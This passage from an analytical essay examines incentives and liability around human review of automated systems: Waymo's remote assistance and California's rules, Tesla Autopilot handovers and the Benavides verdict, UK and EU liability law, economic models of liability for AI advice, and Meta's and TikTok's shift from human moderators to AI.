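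Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. A company that doesn't pay for the delays its cars cause lets them request help from human agents too often, and has little reason to keep spare agents for the day when too many cars need help at once.

### Fewer confirmations

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation from humans. Its lawyer told the commission that the company had designed the confirmation rules to favor asking, out of caution early in its service, and was now making the cars more decisive at dark signals. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage.

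Marking the region is likely to make the system more reliable. Hundreds of cars were sending requests to agents about signals that had all failed for the same reason, and one person can now make that judgement for every car. This gives agents more time for questions that need individual attention, such as whether a police officer is waving a car through.

The value of letting a car proceed when it is less sure depends on how often agents correct the car. Suppose they correctly overrule its plan at one dark signal in 1,000, and a wrong crossing again costs $1,000. Dropping the confirmation then adds $1 of expected loss per crossing. During the surge in the example, that is worth accepting to avoid $70 of delay. At a single broken signal on an empty street, with an agent free to answer in seconds, dropping the confirmation mostly saves Waymo 21 cents of labour and makes the crossing more dangerous.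 Waymo would therefore do better to relax the confirmation rule only when an outage is widespread or the queue is long.

Outsiders can't check which kind of change Waymo has made, because it hasn't published how often agents' answers alter what its cars do. Joseph Augusto, an Uber and Lyft driver and union member, told the commission that Waymo's cars used to be overly cautious but now regularly took risks. He also described near crashes with two that had run red lights. Augusto competes with Waymo for passengers, and a few sightings can't establish a trend. Comparing traffic violations per mile before and after the update would be a useful test.

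### California's emergency rules

State regulators began rewriting their rules for driverless cars before the blackout and finished in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The department, which previously could only suspend or revoke a permit, can now also limit a company's fleet size or where its cars may drive.

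A rule that took effect on July 1, 2026, requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This gives companies a reason to keep enough staff for unusually busy days. But the limit doesn't cover requests from the cars, so a company could meet it during a blackout by moving agents from those requests to the phones, which would leave more cars waiting in the road.

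Companies must also report each "immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops would not qualify, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Another blackout could therefore cause hundreds of long waits for remote advice, few of which would appear in these reports.

The financial penalties are limited. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), a later state law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. Under that law, the ambulance delay might have led to a fine, but the 41-minute transit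 delay would not have.

A company wouldn't keep many spare agents on duty all year to avoid a few $10,000 fines, because doubling a team of 70 would cost about $15 million a year at $25 an hour. But $10,000 would pay for 400 hours of an agent's time, so avoiding one fine could justify calling in extra staff once an emergency begins, or sending someone quickly to move a car.

San Francisco has also looked for ways to recover its own costs. In July 2026 Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a fee for cases in which a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The city already fines Waymo for illegal parking. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports a total of $957,008 from January 2025 to mid-July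 2026, or about $115 per ticket, which is much less than the cost of a long delay to a full bus.

### Fireworks and freeways

Three days after the 30-second rule took effect, Waymo's cars caused another traffic jam in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had gathered for the Fourth of July fireworks. KQED reports that over 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the show and that the gridlock trapped public shuttle buses. Several of the cars ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that some people were stuck behind Waymo cars for more than three hours.

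These reports describe crowds, gridlock and flat batteries rather than a backlog of requests, so they don't show that Waymo's changes for dark signals failed. Remote advice can do little to help a car that has no charge or no room to move. The more important decision was how many cars to send to the event. Mayor Daniel Lurie has asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle large crowds before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches.

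A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines and electronic closures nationwide. It does not currently fund the extra training that public safety agencies would need, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*, so local taxpayers could end up paying for it.

In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Under a ban like this, the company loses time or fares on every trip that would have used a freeway, so it has a much stronger reason to fix the problem than an occasional $10,000 penalty would give it.

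## Cars that hand control back to their drivers

In most automated driving, a customer still sits in the driver's seat and has to take over when the software can't handle a situation. Robotaxi companies pay remote agents to help, but the driver of a private car is unpaid, often has to take over after a long stretch with little to do, and may be blamed for a crash. A carmaker therefore bears almost none of the review cost, and it also avoids much of the error loss if courts treat a crash after a handover as the driver's fault. In that case, it has a reason to rely on drivers even when they are likely to fail.

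### Constant supervision and requests to take over

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must remain fully engaged at all times, according to NHTSA. At Level 3, called conditional automation, drivers may look away from the road in certain conditions but must take over when the car alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5, which include robotaxis, the car does not rely on a driver to take over.

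A Level 3 car defers much as the cost model describes, signalling the driver to take over when its confidence falls too low to continue. A Level 2 car may sound an alert, but its maker in effect assigns the whole journey to a human reviewer, because the driver is responsible for noticing every mistake, including those the software makes with full confidence.

Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car give up the chance to do other things, though nobody pays them for their attention. In an invented example, the car would crash once every 500,000 miles if nobody watched the road, each crash would cost $100,000, and an attentive driver would prevent it. Watching then saves 20 cents a mile, or $12 an hour at 60 mph. If the driver would pay $8 an hour to be free to read messages, watching is worthwhile. But a driver who bears only half the loss saves just $6 an hour by watching, and would do better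 to read.

### How long a driver needs

Researchers usually measure takeover time in simulators, from the car's request to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and an average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive at 70 mph in a simulator and asked them to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the slowest driver would have travelled half a mile. Drivers would probably hurry more in an emergency, but Gold and colleagues found in *"Take over!"* (2013) that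 drivers with five seconds' warning generally made worse decisions than those with seven, though they decided faster.

Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) reports that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a period of automation. In the cost model, the reviewer error rate therefore depends on how much warning the car gives, because a driver who is very reliable after 40 seconds may be nearly useless after one second.

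### Switching off in the last second

In June 2022, NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs, injuring 15 people and killing one. Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, on average. In most of these crashes the car sounded a collision alert just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking at least slowed the car.

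This average doesn't establish why Autopilot switched off. It led some critics to suspect that Tesla had designed the system to do so in order to blame the driver. But a driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment also switches it off, and the software may release control because it can no longer follow the lane. Whatever the cause, less than a second is too little time for most people to respond.

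Many of the drivers could have acted earlier if they had been watching. For 109 crashes, NHTSA later estimated how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a related group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often attentive drivers prevented one. They do suggest that sudden hazards were not the usual reason supervision failed.

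Liability rules could make it profitable for a carmaker to have its system hand control to the driver in an emergency, even if no company has switched its system off to avoid blame. Suppose that, in a certain kind of emergency, the software would crash 2% of the time and a driver with one second's warning would crash 10% of the time. If each crash causes a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 if the software keeps control and $10,000 if it hands over. A maker that must pay the whole loss when its software is driving, but only a tenth when the driver is, expects to pay $2,000 if the software keeps control and $1,000 if it hands over. On average, handing over saves the maker $1,000 and costs everyone else $9,000.

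The simplest remedy is to keep the maker responsible for a period after the handover. If that period covered the crash in this example, the maker would face the full $10,000 and would do better to let the software keep driving.

### The 30-second reporting window

American crash-reporting rules apply this idea to statistics, though not to liability. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so these crashes still count if the system switches off in the last second.

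NHTSA has changed other parts of the order several times. A 2023 amendment defined when a system is "engaged", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Under the latest amendment, which took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user (NHTSA). For cars at Level 3 and above, NHTSA also includes crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed.

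NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. The agency's 2026 filing on the order keeps the 30-second window.

A wide window includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 29 seconds and made an unrelated mistake, so the number of reports overstates how many crashes the automation caused. Tesla uses a narrower window in its own safety statistics, counting a crash if Autopilot switched off within five seconds before impact. That includes the last-second handovers that NHTSA found, but it would miss some crashes in which a driver took over and struggled to steer for ten seconds. The reports also don't establish fault, which a court has to decide from the evidence in each case.

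### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

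McGee had made several mistakes. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains that he was using Autopilot on a two-lane road, although Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. He had also pressed the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit.

But Tesla's software had repeatedly detected that McGee wasn't paying attention. When a driver ignored its warnings, Autopilot switched off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one every four days, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

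In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at trial, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the total loss at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

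Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). The table compares what Tesla would pay under different outcomes with the jury's estimate of the loss.

| Outcome | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment for Tesla on appeal | $0 | 0% |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | 33% |
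| The settlement Tesla turned down | $60 million | 47% |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's compensatory share | $170.4 million | 132% |
| The verdict as it stands | $242.6 million | 188% |

Paying more than 100% of the loss after every crash could make a maker too cautious. But injured people don't always sue or win. If Tesla paid 188% of the loss after half of such crashes and nothing after the others, its average share would be 94%.

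Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit. The appeal was still being briefed in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

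The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations also support Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented McGee's crash. The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that ordinary buyers did not expect these features, and that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it. They warn that companies will abandon useful safety technology if offering some safety features makes them liable for leaving out others.

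The concern about false braking is reasonable, but it applies less to the strikeouts, because Tesla already had software that detected inattention and switched Autopilot off. Making drivers wait longer to turn it back on would have required no new sensor. A longer wait might not have saved Benavides, since people also drop their phones and crash in cars without automation. The jury had to decide whether McGee would have looked away for so long if he hadn't trusted the car to drive.

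### Blame for the person in the seat

Benavides was unusual because the victims were bystanders, while most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault could collect nothing from Tesla. If the driver had been the only victim of the same crash, Tesla's share of the compensation would have fallen from a third to zero in those states.

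The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver, who had been paid to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

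Experiments suggest that the public tends to judge such cases in the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes. When only the human or only the machine made an error, people mostly blamed whichever had made it. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. A carmaker can therefore expect a person in the driver's seat to give it some protection, even if that person had little chance of preventing the crash.

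### Makers that accept responsibility

Mercedes-Benz took a different position when it introduced Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for highways that first went on sale in Germany in 2022. The company said it would accept legal responsibility while the system was driving. It has since described this commitment more narrowly, saying it stands behind the product if the customer follows the instructions and the system doesn't work as designed. Drive Pilot gives the driver about ten seconds to take over when asked. If the driver doesn't, the car stops and turns on its hazard lights.

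Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time but shorter than the slowest responses in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, so the automatic stop is essential. Mercedes also limited the system to certain roads, good weather and moderate speeds. A company that expects to pay for its software's mistakes has good reason to use it only where mistakes are rare. But these limits mean drivers can use the system less often, which makes it less attractive to buyers. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and costs were high.

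In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by law instead of leaving it to a company's promise. Each car that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company that answers for how it drives. The person in the seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

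The Act also requires the car to give the user-in-charge enough time to respond to a request to take control, called a transition demand. The immunity continues until that time runs out or the person takes control, so a company can't avoid responsibility by switching its system off at the last second. After the period ends, the user-in-charge has a driver's legal duties again, but the car must still be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. For injuries, an earlier British law requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

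Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force. The government has been consulting on the detailed rules. It brought forward permits for trials of driverless passenger services to 2026 and plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Until then, someone using driver assistance in Britain remains legally responsible for the driving.

### The European rules from December 9, 2026

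The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused harm. This was already true of ordinary goods, but the new directive explicitly covers software and AI systems. It also makes a company responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, which matters for cars whose driving software changes after the sale.

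Two other changes could affect cases like Benavides. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. Electrek reports that the trial judge in Benavides penalised Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Courts will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

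The directive also prevents a maker from paying a bystander less because someone else was partly at fault. If a European court had found the same defect and the same loss as the Miami jury, the maker would have owed the victims all $129 million and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. It would have owed no punitive damages under the directive, so it would have paid three times Tesla's compensatory share but little more than half of the actual verdict against Tesla. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so a distracted driver would have a weaker claim than a bystander.

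The directive does not settle who is liable when a user is careless with a product that has no defect. National law still covers those cases. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in February 2025 (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*).

### Liability and the user who can check

Would it be safer to make the driver pay or the maker? Economists have studied a more general form of this problem. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who can use an AI system's advice when deciding whether to take a risk. The model has four steps:

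- The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the user can't observe, and sets a price.
- The user buys the system and receives advice. If the AI is unreliable in that case, its advice is no better than a coin toss.
- The user can pay to check the advice, which may reveal that it is unreliable.
- The user takes the risk or chooses a safe alternative, and somebody pays if a third party is harmed.

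The paper gives a numerical example, expressed here in thousands of dollars. Taking the risk earns the user $4,000. There is a 30% chance that the situation is bad, in which case taking the risk does $20,000 of harm to someone else and costs the user $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and detects 80% of unreliable advice. If the AI is reliable 60% of the time and advises taking the risk, the user can expect the following gains.

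| Who pays for the harm | User doesn't check | User checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | $1,700 | $2,300 |
| Developer | $3,600 | $2,700 |

A user who is liable for the harm gains $600 by checking. If the developer is liable instead, the user loses $900 by checking, because it takes effort and sometimes leads the user to give up a profitable risk whose harm the developer would have paid for. With these numbers, a liable user checks when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time, ignores it when it is less reliable, and trusts it without checking when it is more reliable. De Chiara and colleagues prove that a liable user makes the best decisions for society about checking and taking risks, given the AI's accuracy.

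User liability doesn't improve that accuracy. Buyers can't observe the developer's investment, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for mistakes, so it invests nothing beyond the existing technology. If the developer is liable and nobody checks, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it $30 in expected damages, which gives it a reason to invest.

Better checking weakens that reason. If users have some other motive to check, such as their reputation, and detect 80% of unreliable advice, an extra percentage point of accuracy saves the developer only $6, or $3 if they detect 90%. It makes sense for the developer to invest somewhat less in preventing errors that users will catch. But the developer ignores what better accuracy is worth to the user, so it may cut its investment too far. It may even prefer to keep the system unreliable enough that users still feel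 the need to check, because their checks reduce its damages at no cost to it.

The best liability rule depends on how good the AI is. User liability can be better only if it leads people to check the AI when checking is worthwhile. Once the AI is good enough that checking adds little, developer liability is better because it still encourages improvement. If buyers could observe accuracy, user liability would produce the best result for both checking and improvement, since developers could charge more for a more accurate system.

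### When drivers trust the car too much

Obidzinski and Oytana begin from that more favourable case, in which buyers know how accurate the AI is. They find that making the user fully liable leads to the right accuracy and effort if users judge that accuracy correctly. They then ask what happens if users overestimate how often the AI is right.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but the user believes it is right 98% of the time. The user sees a 2% risk of error instead of the true 10%, so extra care appears to prevent only a fifth of the harm it really would. If fully liable, this user makes the same effort as a well-informed user who bears a fifth of the liability. Overconfidence can also do more damage as the technology improves. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases and the user believes it fails once in 10,000, care appears to have only a tenth of its real value.

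The paper finds that shifting part of the liability to the maker helps only under certain conditions. It leaves a smaller share for the user, who was already making too little effort. The effect on accuracy depends on how buyers judge improvements. If they exaggerate the benefit of each improvement, the maker can profit by investing too much in accuracy, and the user then makes even less effort. Giving the maker some of the liability reduces this overinvestment, which can make the user more careful. If buyers underestimate the benefit, the maker invests too little, and shared liability could make accuracy better or worse.

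Another remedy is to correct users' overconfidence. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a company with no competitors has no reason to do this, since overconfident customers will pay more. A company might encourage the overconfidence instead. For example, Marquette Law School describes a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The British Act restricts this kind of marketing for cars that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving.

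### The models on the road

De Chiara and colleagues have professionals in mind, and Obidzinski and Oytana say explicitly that they study systems that give advice, not self-driving cars, so neither paper is meant to model a driver with seconds to react. A doctor can check a diagnosis before starting treatment, but a driver has to detect the mistake while the car is moving. If Autopilot switches off half a second before impact, a check has almost no chance of succeeding, however much liability the driver faces. Liability can only encourage the driver to watch during the miles before that.

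The case for moving liability to the maker as technology improves fits the Mercedes promise and the British law, which both make the maker responsible when the car is good enough that the driver doesn't have to watch. User liability is harder to justify at Level 2, where it is supposed to make drivers pay attention. Drivers already risk their own lives if they look away, and De Chiara and colleagues observe that someone who bears all the harm personally has the same incentives as a fully liable user. Yet McGee looked for his phone at 62 mph, which is easier to explain with Obidzinski and Oytana's overconfident user. In the earlier example, a driver who thought crashes were ten times rarer than they are would value watching at $1.20 an hour instead of $12, and would pick up the phone even if liable for the whole loss.

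Shifting liability to the maker might also reduce drivers' attention less than it does in the model's numerical illustration, because drivers fear injury. In the illustration, a user who isn't liable loses only some reputation when things go wrong, whereas a driver could be killed, and compensation can't make up for that.

Both papers assume that whoever is liable can pay. McGee's 67% of the loss came to about $86 million, which hardly any driver could afford. A driver who can pay only $1 million has no more financial reason to avoid an $86 million crash than a $1 million one. In earlier work that both papers cite, Hay and Spier suggest making the manufacturer liable for whatever the user can't pay. The European directive comes close to this for bystanders, but only if the product is defective.

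In both models, the maker can only make the AI more accurate. It can't improve the user's supervision, which is the most important omission for driving. The plaintiffs in Benavides wanted Tesla to monitor drivers better and lock out those who repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did strengthen its warnings through a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, after pressure from NHTSA. Liability can encourage such changes even if the driving software stays the same. Suppose an owner drives 5,000 miles a year with Level 2 assistance, and each unwatched mile carries the earlier expected loss of 20 cents. If better monitoring raised the share of miles with an attentive driver from 80% to 90%, it would prevent $100 of expected loss a year. A maker that could always blame the driver would save nothing, but one that bore a third of the loss would save about $330 over ten years, probably more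 than a camera costs.

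## Meta and TikTok replace human moderators with AI

Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and TikTok pay people to check doubtful posts, but most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on viewers or on the person who posted. The cost model therefore predicts that both companies will check too few posts. Both have cut moderation jobs since 2025. However, the AI replacing moderators may make fewer mistakes than they did, in which case some of the cuts would make sense even if the companies bore all the harm from wrong decisions.

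### How a post reaches a person

When someone posts on Facebook, an AI model estimates whether the post breaks a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The software may delete a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, and less certain cases go into a queue for human review (Meta's *How We Review Content*, 2020).

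Meta ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, rather than by order of arrival. This resembles ranking cases by the expected saving from review. Software can also handle user reports, so reporting a post doesn't guarantee that a person will look at it. Since 2025, Meta has used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless.

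A post near the bottom of the queue may never reach a reviewer. If it is still online, it usually stays there, and if software has deleted it, it stays deleted unless the poster wins an appeal. Meta saves the cost of the review, while any mistake harms viewers or the poster.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to rule on disputed posts, decided a case of this kind in September 2026. Its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, describes a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but no human reviewed it at either stage. The video and the album containing it received more than 5,000 views. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. An earlier human review might well have left it up, though, because Meta looked at it again when the Board took up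 the case and concluded that it broke no rule. A minority of the Board agreed that it wasn't hate speech.

Suppose each view of a seriously harmful post does two cents of harm (an invented figure), so 5,000 views do $100. If a review costs $1 and reviewers make no mistakes, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 1%. A platform that bears only 2% of the harm would pay for the review only if that chance were above 50%. Speed also matters, since a reviewer who reaches the post after 80% of the views can prevent only $20 of harm.

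### Fewer moderators

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside companies to enforce its rules and more on advanced AI (Meta, 2026). Those companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in June that LLMs had already replaced human reviewers in about half of the cases Meta would once have sent to them. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the story, says Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars annually. Meta denies that cost is the motive.

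In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). AI may not be the only reason. A minority union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it says were retaliation for legal action that more than half of the workers had begun over alleged pay discrimination. Meta also cut 8,000 of its own jobs in May 2026, including some in teams that handle harmful content (APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*).

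Meta has since become more cautious about replacing its own staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60% but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. That plan covered the whole company, so it is weak evidence about moderation, where a model mainly has to classify posts.

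*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The rest came to about 5.6 million videos, or 60,000 a day. The 97% figure covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure what share of all harmful videos the software caught. It also doesn't measure how accurate the software was.

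In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In 2026 it cut more trust and safety jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). It then announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, some of them in moderation (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin it planned to cut about 300 jobs overall, after creating 320 new ones, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

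### What a review costs, and whom it injures

Neither company publishes the cost of a review, so most of the evidence comes from the press and the courts. The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators working for a Facebook contractor in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year. Time reported in 2022 that some Facebook moderators in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

Contractors charge more than they pay in wages. In 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook paid Accenture at least $500 million a year and that Accenture supplied more than a third of Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators. That is around $100,000 per moderator, or $50 an hour. Assuming a moderator checks 50 posts an hour, each review costs Facebook about $1, compared with three cents in wages for the same review in Nairobi.

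The reported saving of several billion dollars seems too large to come from content review alone. Meta's *Detecting violations* gives a total of over 15,000 reviewers. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost about $1.5 billion a year, and many work in countries where labour is much cheaper. The saving would probably have to include other work, such as customer support.

The work can also harm moderators' mental health. Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the job involved watching terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered 11,250 people, so it averaged about $4,600 each before legal fees. A moderator might check 100,000 posts in a year, which would make the average payment less than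 five cents per post. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor Sama, according to reports filed in court in 2024.

If a company doesn't pay for these injuries, it bears only part of the cost of a review and has some reason to send human reviewers too many graphic posts. Automating the review of such posts is a benefit, even if it never appears in Meta's accounts. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* lists it as an advantage of Meta's plan.

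The benefit may be smaller than one would expect from the number of automated reviews. Suppose two in every ten posts in a queue are disturbing and an LLM clears six of the harmless ones. Half of the remaining posts are disturbing, so each moderator sees more such posts per hour, although fewer moderators may be needed. Some exposure also shifts to the people who label training examples for AI. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 Time investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an early ChatGPT model.

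### More confidence before a removal

In January 2025, before the latest cuts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking a post down. They would also stop searching for less serious violations, and Meta would act on those only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

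In the cost model, requiring more confidence sends more cases to people. Meta's change had this effect only partly. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) describes extra layers of review before some removals, but also describes switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes. Many posts that software would once have deleted probably stayed up without anyone looking at them.

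Mistaken removals fell sharply. Meta estimated that in December 2024 one or two in every ten removals were wrong, excluding its action against large spam attacks. By August 2025 it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Its first worldwide figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), put correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

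Much of the fall in wrong removals must have come from removing less. If wrong removals fell by 75% while their share of all removals fell from 15% to 9%, total removals must have fallen by 58%. This estimate is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures. But removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals of bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million (EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, 2025). SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that Meta's numbers improved partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

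Meta measures the other kind of error, failing to remove content that breaks its rules, by prevalence, which is its estimate of the share of all content views that are of such content. In early 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly, that of violent and graphic content rose much more, and most other categories hardly changed.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
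|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and its efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

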